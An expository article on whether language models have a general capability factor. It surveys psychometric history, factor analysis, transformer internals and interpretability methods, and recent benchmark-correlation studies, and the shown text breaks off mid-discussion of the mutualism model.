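# Is there a general-capability factor inside language models, and what would follow if there were?

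## Background: correlated test scores, factor analysis and the parts of a language model

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others, much as people do, and a single number can summarise much of this pattern. The question is whether that number reflects a mechanism that a model uses for many kinds of task and that makes some models better than others at all of them. The answer affects how people test models and forecast dangerous abilities, and whether they can remove one ability and keep the rest.

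A correlation between scores on two tests ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a score on one test is no help in guessing the score on the other, and 1 means that it determines the other score exactly. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 standard tests of AI models and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on two tests. A *statistical general factor* is a single variable, computed from many test-takers' scores, that summarises what the tests have in common. An *internal general factor* would be a structure inside a model that serves many kinds of tasks and whose strength helps to explain how well the model does on all of them. Researchers can compute a statistical factor from scores alone, but they have to examine a model's internals to find an internal one.

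### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman started this line of research with measurements he reported in *General Intelligence* in 1904. At a school that prepared boys for Harrow, he collected the boys' standing in four subjects and a ranking of their musical talent. He also used a single stretched wire to test how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. The main results for pitch come from the 22 boys who took music lessons.

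| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. The lowest is between pitch and music, so a boy's rank in music predicted his rank in classics better than his rank in pitch. This is odd if musical talent depends mainly on a good ear.

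Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether one thing or several lay behind the correlations, and he declined to discuss what it might be. He was bolder about its reach. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation between what the sensory tests shared and what the intellectual gradings shared at 1, a complete identity. Two of the corrected figures behind that conclusion were 1.01 and 1.04. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so these figures show how rough the correction was with so few children.

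Scores on all tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, a finding psychologists now call the *positive manifold*. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which looks for the same pattern in birds, the best evidence comes from full IQ tests, which typically combine 11 to 17 measures of memory, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and analogy. However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, cites archived data from hundreds of IQ tests in which low, zero and negative correlations often appear. It suggests dropping the items responsible from later versions of a test. Doing so will make the correlations more consistently positive, so the manifold found in those versions will partly reflect how the items were selected.

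### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea fits into a short equation. Put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and do the same for a general ability *g*. Then:

score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + specific part of test *i*

The number λᵢ is the *loading* of test *i*, which measures how strongly the test is related to the factor and usually lies between 0 and 1. The specific part covers whatever only that test calls for, as well as luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another. The correlation of tests 1 and 2 is the product of each person's two scores, averaged over everyone. Because of the assumption, the products that involve a specific part average out to zero, which leaves λ₁ × λ₂ times the average of *g* squared. That average is 1, so the correlation is the product of the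 two loadings.

Take three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, tests 1 and 3 at 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56. A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 gives λ₁² × λ₂ × λ₃, and dividing by 0.56 takes out λ₂ × λ₃:

λ₁² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

The loading of test 1 is therefore 0.9. Its square, 0.81, is the share of the variance in test 1 that *g* accounts for, and the specific part accounts for the other 19%.

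Three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations, so three tests can hardly show that the model is wrong, but four can. If a fourth test has a loading of 0.6, its correlations with the others are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives 0.3024 each time (0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 or 0.54 × 0.56). For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close enough to make a single factor plausible. *Factor analysis* is the general method, which looks for the loadings that come nearest to reproducing all the correlations at once, for any number of tests.

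A factor model's good fit to the data is weak evidence about causes. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2008), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, explains that when a model has two or more factors, a statistician can rotate them into a different set, with different loadings on the tests, without changing the fit. If we read the factors as causes, the two sets contradict each other, and we can't use the fit to choose between them.

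Physical fitness is a more familiar example. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) looked at physical test results from 283 male college students in Michigan and found that most of the correlations were positive and none were negative. "Fitness" is a fair summary of such data, but nobody expects to find a single number in the body that sets how well a person runs, balances and throws. One commenter reasonably objected that temperature also has many causes but is still a real quantity. The question remains open because the correlations could arise with or without a single underlying quantity, and psychologists have several rival explanations for them.

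### Principal components and group factors

Many studies compute *principal components* instead of fitting a factor model. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first one uses the weights that capture the most variance. The fraction it captures is its *share of variance explained*. With six unrelated tests, the first component would capture about a sixth of the variance, or 17%. In human intelligence tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

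Factor analysis treats each test score as a sum of hidden factors and a part specific to that test. Principal component analysis assumes no hidden factors and computes each component as a sum of the scores, and the Carnegie Mellon notes call it purely descriptive.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis also give different numbers. A chapter of William Revelle's psychometrics textbook, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, works through six tests with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4. Factor analysis recovers those loadings exactly, and the factor explains 45% of the variance. The first principal component of the same correlations has loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50 and explains 52%, because it also includes some of the specific variance that factor analysis excludes. Jensen (1984), in *General Intelligence Factor*, lists the first component among the accepted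 ways of extracting *g*, usually with only slightly different results. The first component is good enough for ordering tests by their loadings, and in Revelle's example both methods give the same order. Comparing the percentage of variance explained across studies is riskier, since a difference in method alone can produce a gap like the one between 45% and 52%.

Similar tests tend to correlate more strongly with one another than *g* predicts, so psychologists add *group factors* beneath it. Two common ones are *fluid ability*, the capacity to reason and solve new problems, and *crystallised ability*, which rests on accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, describes John Carroll's influential 1993 hierarchy, which has over 70 specific abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. Specialists in human testing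 disagree about whether *g* belongs there. Raymond Cattell and John Horn, for example, kept the broad abilities but rejected the single factor above them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of *layers*. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

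Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. In large models it can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token. The model uses the same stream for translation, arithmetic and small talk.

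Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, reads from the streams of those tokens, and writes the result into the stream of the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each works on a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The second part is a set of *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed curve, and writes the result back at the same token. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and runs again.

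A model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its computations, start out random. During *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Developers usually follow this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody assigns parts of the network to subjects such as chemistry or French beforehand, so any specialisation arises during training, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

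### How researchers test a component

A *component* here is any part of the network that researchers can study on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The term is unrelated to principal components. The crudest experiment is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output to see which tasks the model does worse on. The replacement may be zeros or the component's average output over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

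Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activity at that moment carries the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component can disturb the answer if the component carries any of this information. *Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity, then runs the Colosseum prompt again while overwriting one component's activity with its saved activity. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching in activity from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify components that carry information about the language.

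Copying activity from a working prompt into a spoiled one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, especially where the model has backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual one. In one study the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked much less important than it was. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching and ablation depend on different quantities. In one constructed case, patching any single component changes the model's answer, but ablating any one of them moves the model only halfway to a different answer, so the answer stays the same.

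Ablation can also overstate a component's importance, because a large enough disturbance will damage a network regardless of what the component does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, therefore examines how much of the effect would follow from any disturbance of the same size at the same place. This matters when looking for a general mechanism. If removing a component hurts every task, the component may serve them all, or the removal may just have disrupted the whole network.

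### Differences between models, and what happens inside one

Correlations between test scores describe differences among test-takers, so they don't measure what all the test-takers have in equal measure. Everyone who sits an exam needs a beating heart, but differences in hearts explain almost none of the variation in marks. Likewise, every language model might rely on one mechanism for every task, but if it worked equally well in all the models, it would add nothing to a statistical general factor. A general factor could also appear without a common mechanism, if models with more training were better at every task because of thousands of separate improvements.

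In people, the pattern of correlations between test scores across individuals differs from the pattern within one individual over time. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months. The general factor was much less prominent in one person's day-to-day changes than in the differences between people, and the within-person pattern varied from one person to the next.

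A language model with fixed weights doesn't have good and bad days as a person does. The nearest equivalents are the changes in a model over the course of its training and the changes that result when an experimenter disturbs its components. Score tables can show how models differ, but finding out what happens inside a model takes experiments such as ablation and patching. An internal general factor would have to show up in both the score tables and the experiments.

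## The general factor in language-model scores

To look for a statistical general factor in language models, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, or standard test of AI models, as one test in a battery. Leaderboards publish the scores, so the data are easy to get, and about a dozen such analyses have appeared since 2023. Nearly all of them find one dominant factor. Estimates of its size range from about half of the variance to 95%, and the number of smaller factors also varies between analyses.

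### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models, many of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 language tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that weighs a statistical model's fit against its simplicity, they found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and comprehension, the largest, explained 33%. Language models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which fits awkwardly with the idea of one ability that raises all scores. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly,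 as the researchers expected with so few language models.

Three factors can still have a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. If we treat the three factors as three tests, the calculation from the previous section gives comprehension a squared loading of (0.51 × 0.43) / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. On these figures, a general factor would be the same as the comprehension factor. But with 29 models, the true correlation behind the 0.22 could be zero or 0.5, so the data are consistent with a general factor but give little evidence for one.

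Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, used far more models and got a much simpler result. A single factor explained 85% of the variance both among all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and among a second sample of 88 models on another set of tests. Ilić then repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests from the leaderboard and computed a general factor from each. The models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average.

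The tests were very similar, which makes this stability less remarkable. Of the 22 tests in the main analysis, 19 were subjects such as marketing, virology and world religions from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Many of the models were similar too. Developers often take a published model, train it a little further and submit the result under a new name. Judging by their names, at least three of the 25 models that Ilić lists as examples are versions of Meta's Llama 2.

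In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed copies from a set of 3,862 models, keeping the 591 they considered distinct. All correlations between scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. We can't attribute the drop from 85% to the removal of copies alone, because the tests and statistical method also changed.

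The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for people. Part of the gap may come from measurement. Half of their tests had 300 questions or more, and a model doesn't tire or lose concentration, so luck affects its score less. Among the six shortest tests, which had 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

They stopped short of calling the factor intelligence. The battery had no spatial tests and no good test of fluid ability, because two of the three tests meant to measure it were mathematical. They also argued that an intelligence test must use problems that are new to the test-taker, which is hard to guarantee for a system trained on a vast amount of text. They therefore left open whether the factor represents intelligence or general *achievement*, meaning how much a model has learned. An achievement factor could arise without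 a common mechanism.

### Newer models and larger tables

The median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI reports comes from more recent benchmarks, which it sorts into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

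Several analyses compute the factor itself. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses ten popular benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, includes four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collect published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. More than three quarters of their table is empty, so they compute components for smaller blocks with no missing scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracks the factor over time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity tasks.

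| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
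| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (largest of three) |

Every figure is above the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests, except for the three-factor solution in the last row. Some rows give principal components and others give factors, so small differences between rows mean little.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component captures about half of the variance in the scores behind Epoch's capability index, a single number for a model's overall ability. That is lower than most of the figures in the table. All the benchmarks listed for that component have positive weights of similar size, so it is as general as the first components in the other studies. It may explain less of the variance partly because the benchmarks are more varied. They include understanding video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game.

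### How many dimensions?

Many of these studies use *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. The researcher generates random tables of the same shape as the real one, computes their components, and keeps a real component only if it is larger than nearly all of its random counterparts. Using this rule, Zhu and Krakauer both keep a single factor.

The second component in Epoch AI's data is a borderline case. It gives positive weights to simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. When every weight in the first component is positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights, because the method requires the two components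 to be unrelated. Claude models scored lower in advanced mathematics than their overall level would predict, but this doesn't mean they are bad at it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also find a second component, with several Claude models at one end and competition mathematics at the other. In their data, though, coding and long-document tasks are at the Claude end, and web-search tasks are at the mathematics end. Both analyses show a little structure beyond the general factor, but that structure is only partly the same in each.

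Another way to estimate the number of factors is to compare how well different numbers of them predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and estimated them from the rest. Their error was lowest with two factors and rose when they added more. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For the four professional-work benchmarks, a plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors beat the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. So a second dimension probably exists, but it adds only a few percentage points to the variance that a single number explains. Parallel analysis can miss a dimension that small in a sample of 96.

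Researchers find more factors when they use looser rules for deciding which ones to keep. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and described several skill-like factors. Zhu puts their number at eight and points out that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

A statistical model from September 2026 extends Epoch AI's index to four skill axes. Each test-taker has an ability on each axis, and each benchmark has a loading on each axis. The axes correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests.

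The data are sparse, with scores in only 6% of the table, or about six for each test-taker. From the data alone, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes, so the modellers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less specialised people on every axis, and that each release in a family of models probably improves on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, although four still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

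On scores left out of the fit, the four-axis model beat a single axis by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on a statistical scale of predictive accuracy. The two assumptions contributed only about 107 of those points, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. Some of it probably comes from including people as well as language models among the test-takers. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and a single axis can't fit both patterns. The axis for older question-answering tests also partly reflects release dates, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

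### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and then declined. The analysis divides models into periods and computes the first component within each, using four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when developers began releasing models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

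The last figure comes from four models. With so few, two unrelated tests have an average squared correlation of one third by chance alone. The first component would therefore capture at least half of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common. A result of 64% is hardly distinguishable from that. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and calls the result descriptive.

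The earlier decline has slightly better support. On five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 77% in the second, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers pursuing different designs. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the tests less room to separate the models. And when Krakauer pools all the models in order of release instead of splitting them into periods, the first component on the four benchmarks never drops below 90%.

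In the same data, HumanEval scores have a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Early models have no MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison excludes the weakest models, which would have done badly on both tests and raised the correlation. Still, the result suggests that recent models that are better at programming don't necessarily have broader knowledge.

Krakauer also looks for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks. The ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. Krakauer concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. The resulting differences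 always add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The average of −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stay positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

### Why the figures differ

The mix of old and new models probably has the largest effect. Suppose a table contains equal numbers of models from two generations. The older models average 40 on every test and the newer ones 60, with a standard deviation of 5 within each generation, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated within each generation. Across the whole table, any two tests would still correlate at 0.8 because of the gap between generations, and with ten tests the first component would explain 82% of the variance. A researcher would find a strong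 general factor even though a model's score on one test would not help predict how it compares with others of its generation on another.

Real tables have this problem to varying degrees. Epoch AI warns that one of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models from December 2024 onwards, and the ranking of models that close together can vary more from test to test.

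The results also depend on the choice of tests. The highest figure in the table, 95%, comes from a battery in which every task concerns cybersecurity. A narrow battery can't show whether models differ in other skills. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three tests of factual knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measure almost the same thing.

Tests that are much too easy or too hard usually weaken the factor, because nearly all the models score close to the maximum or to the guessing level, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Ilić removed the subjects on which too many models scored near the guessing level, which probably helped raise the share to 85%. College mathematics stayed in, although models averaged 31% on it and guessing would give 25%. Its loading was 0.74, while most of the others were above 0.9.

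Closely related models make a sample look larger than it is, but their effect on the size of the factor is hard to predict. Zhu's table lists some models more than once, at different settings for how long they reason. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Merging the duplicates reduces the table from 96 rows to 89 and raises that share to 90%, so the estimate is too sensitive to the choice of rows to be precise. These shares also leave out the variance specific to each benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table above.

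The last difficulty is missing scores. Epoch AI fills each gap using the five nearest neighbours, which assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks will have similar results on others, and this is close to assuming the pattern under investigation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fill their full table using two factors, so a third can't appear in the completed table. They therefore checked the first component against the published scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. Their blocks without gaps avoid the problem but include fewer models. Only six models have scores on all 13 benchmarks in the widest block.

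### Controlling for size and release date

If the factor came entirely from differences in model size or age, adjusting for them should remove it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for size across 4,395 models and 19 language and reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of weights, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to about 49%.

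Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis with five factors, one factor carried 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which lets size influence the factors directly, the two largest carried 41% and 36%. But that analysis also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range. A version with the rescaled scores and no information about size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore broke up the dominant factor, and controlling for size made almost no difference to the split. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence of what size contributes.

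Developers rarely publish the number of weights in their newest commercial models, so researchers adjust for release date instead. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each of five benchmarks. The first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Zhu did much the same with 12 benchmarks, and the first factor's portion of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Parallel analysis still kept one factor in both studies.

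Adjusting for release date doesn't necessarily make the figure more accurate. As Zhu points out, newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so the release date reflects real progress as well as the passage of time. If developers had strengthened one mechanism that serves every task, it would be stronger in later models, and subtracting the time trend would remove much of its effect. The adjusted figure describes how models of about the same age differ, which is what a buyer choosing among this month's models needs to know, while the unadjusted figure also includes improvements over time.

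The factor remains after each of these adjustments. With model size or date removed, the largest component still accounts for between about half and three quarters of the variance, at least as much as in human intelligence tests. Language models have a strong statistical general factor, but its size depends on the models sampled and the tests used.

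## Why scores correlate: four psychological explanations

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about why people's test scores correlate. On the *common-cause account*, one underlying ability affects performance on every test. On the *sampling account*, each test draws on many small elements, and any two tests share some of them. On the *mutualism account*, abilities start out separate and come to correlate because each helps the others grow. On the *process-overlap account*, most tests need some of the same limited general processes, alongside specific ones. All four can produce the positive manifold, so choosing between them requires evidence other than the correlations. For people, much of that evidence comes from brain scans and brain injuries.

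### A common cause

Spearman thought of *g* as a mental energy that a person can apply to any task, with some tasks requiring more of it than others. If so, a tester should be able to measure *g* equally well with words, numbers or shapes, as long as the task is complex enough. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator.

There is good evidence for that principle. According to figures Krakauer cites, the general factors from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95. Vocabulary tests and abstract visual puzzles both have high loadings, although they look nothing alike. This is the best argument for a common cause, but it isn't decisive, because two broad batteries would also produce nearly the same factor if every test drew on one large pool of small elements.

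Those who attribute the correlations to a common cause disagree about what kind of thing it is. It could be one ability that contributes to every task, or a property shared by separate abilities that makes all of them better or worse. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) quotes Arthur Jensen, a leading *g* theorist, as denying that *g* is a mental process. Jensen thought it might reflect the speed of mental operations, which would affect all of a person's abilities even if they were otherwise separate.

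The main objection is that nobody has found the cause. Jensen acknowledged in *General Intelligence Factor* (1984) that there was no generally accepted theory of what *g* is. One later candidate, the condition of the white matter that connects the brain's regions, looked promising but explained only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Performance on very simple mental tasks correlates with IQ at less than 0.30. Kovacs and Conway also cite research in which such tasks hardly correlated with one another, although each correlated with *g*. This pattern is easier to explain if *g* has several sources.

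The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century is another difficulty. Scores on abstract reasoning tests rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by 2 or 3 points in half a century. An increase in one general ability should have raised all of these scores. Some *g* theorists reply that the gains were in specific abilities and left *g* unchanged, but this is disputed.

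Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor with a positive loading on every test. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity, so finding the factor again in new data is no stronger evidence of a common cause than the positive correlations themselves.

### Sampling

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, used dice to show that test scores could appear to have a general factor when they had none. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), each of 145 dice stood for one element of ability, and a boy's score on a test was the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five of the ten. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class.

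Spearman's formula for detecting a general factor should give 1 if there is one. Thomson's dice gave an average of 1.04. He calculated that distinguishing his correlations from those of a similar table with a real general factor would require testing more than a thousand boys. He concluded only that the mathematics left the existence of general ability an open question.

The correlation between two such tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in each. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so the expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

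Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps to get this result. Thomson had, since a single counterexample was all he needed, but he later showed that random overlaps work too. Suppose the mind has *N* independent elements, all equally variable from person to person, and a score is the sum of the elements that a test draws on. Test *i* draws on each element with probability *p*ᵢ, and test *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. On average:

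- test *i* uses *p*ᵢ*N* elements and test *j* uses *p*ⱼ*N*
- both tests use *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* of the same elements, because an element has to be drawn twice.

Putting these numbers into the rule for dice gives the expected correlation when *N* is large:

*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* / √(*p*ᵢ*N* × *p*ⱼ*N*) = √(*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ)

If one test uses 80 of 100 elements and another uses 60, they share about 48. Their correlation is 48 / √(80 × 60), or 0.69.

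A one-factor model produces exactly this pattern if each test's loading is the square root of the fraction of elements it uses. Here the loadings would be 0.89 and 0.77, and their product is again 0.69. If four tests are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives √(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄) however the tests are paired, so the data also pass the first section's check for a single factor. A researcher who had only the scores would find a general factor, but a high loading would really mean that a test used a large share of the elements.

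Any one set of random draws will depart from this pattern a little. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, calculated how much, using the difference between two of those products, which is zero in a one-factor model. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.20 in an imaginary mind with six elements and 0.13 in one with 12. The variance is proportional to 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of elements, so with 1,000 elements the standard deviation would be about 0.014, too small to notice in most studies.

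Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, concluded that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of online notes, agrees that correlations can't distinguish them but suggests looking at how people's true scores are distributed. True scores would lie along a line if there were only one factor plus noise, but could spread out in every direction if there were many elements. This test would work only if the specific part of each score were pure noise, because any lasting skill in it would spread out the true scores in a one-factor model too.

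Thomson concluded from this that a single factor shows that "the mind has hardly any structure". Measurements of the body have to follow its structure, such as its arms and legs, but he thought a mental test could use almost any combination of elements, and that this freedom produces the simple pattern of a single factor. Additional factors, such as one for verbal tests, show where education and language have tied some elements together. If language models are like this, their strong general factor is a sign that they lack a central mechanism.

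Critics have pointed to correlations that don't fit this account. A narrow test should use few elements and have a low loading, but some narrow tests have high ones. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need much the same elements, yet they correlate only modestly. Defenders can fairly answer that how a test looks is a poor guide to the elements it uses, but this makes the account hard to refute unless someone identifies the elements.

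Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory. If any element can help with any test, each element is a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of elements a test uses plays the same role as its loading on the general factor. The two theories are equivalent as descriptions of the scores, but they differ about what produces them. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to data and describes their accounts of the brain as radically different. Destroying Spearman's single general ability would impair performance on every test, while destroying a few out of a thousand of Thomson's elements would hardly affect any.

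### Mutualism

Suppose that lakes with clean water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of fish. An ecologist wouldn't need to look for a general factor of lake quality, because the parts of a lake can improve one another. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, applied this idea to mental abilities, using an equation from ecology:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

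The left side is how fast ability *i* is growing, and *x*ᵢ is its current level. The first term on the right describes how the ability would grow by itself. Growth is rapid at first and stops when the ability reaches its limit, *K*ᵢ, while *a*ᵢ controls how quickly this happens. The second term adds up the effects of all the other abilities. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* speeds up the growth of ability *i*, as when a better memory makes it easier to learn a new strategy. The limits *K*ᵢ differ from person to person, but the strengths *M*ᵢⱼ are the same for everyone.

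Growth ends when the right side equals zero, which happens when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

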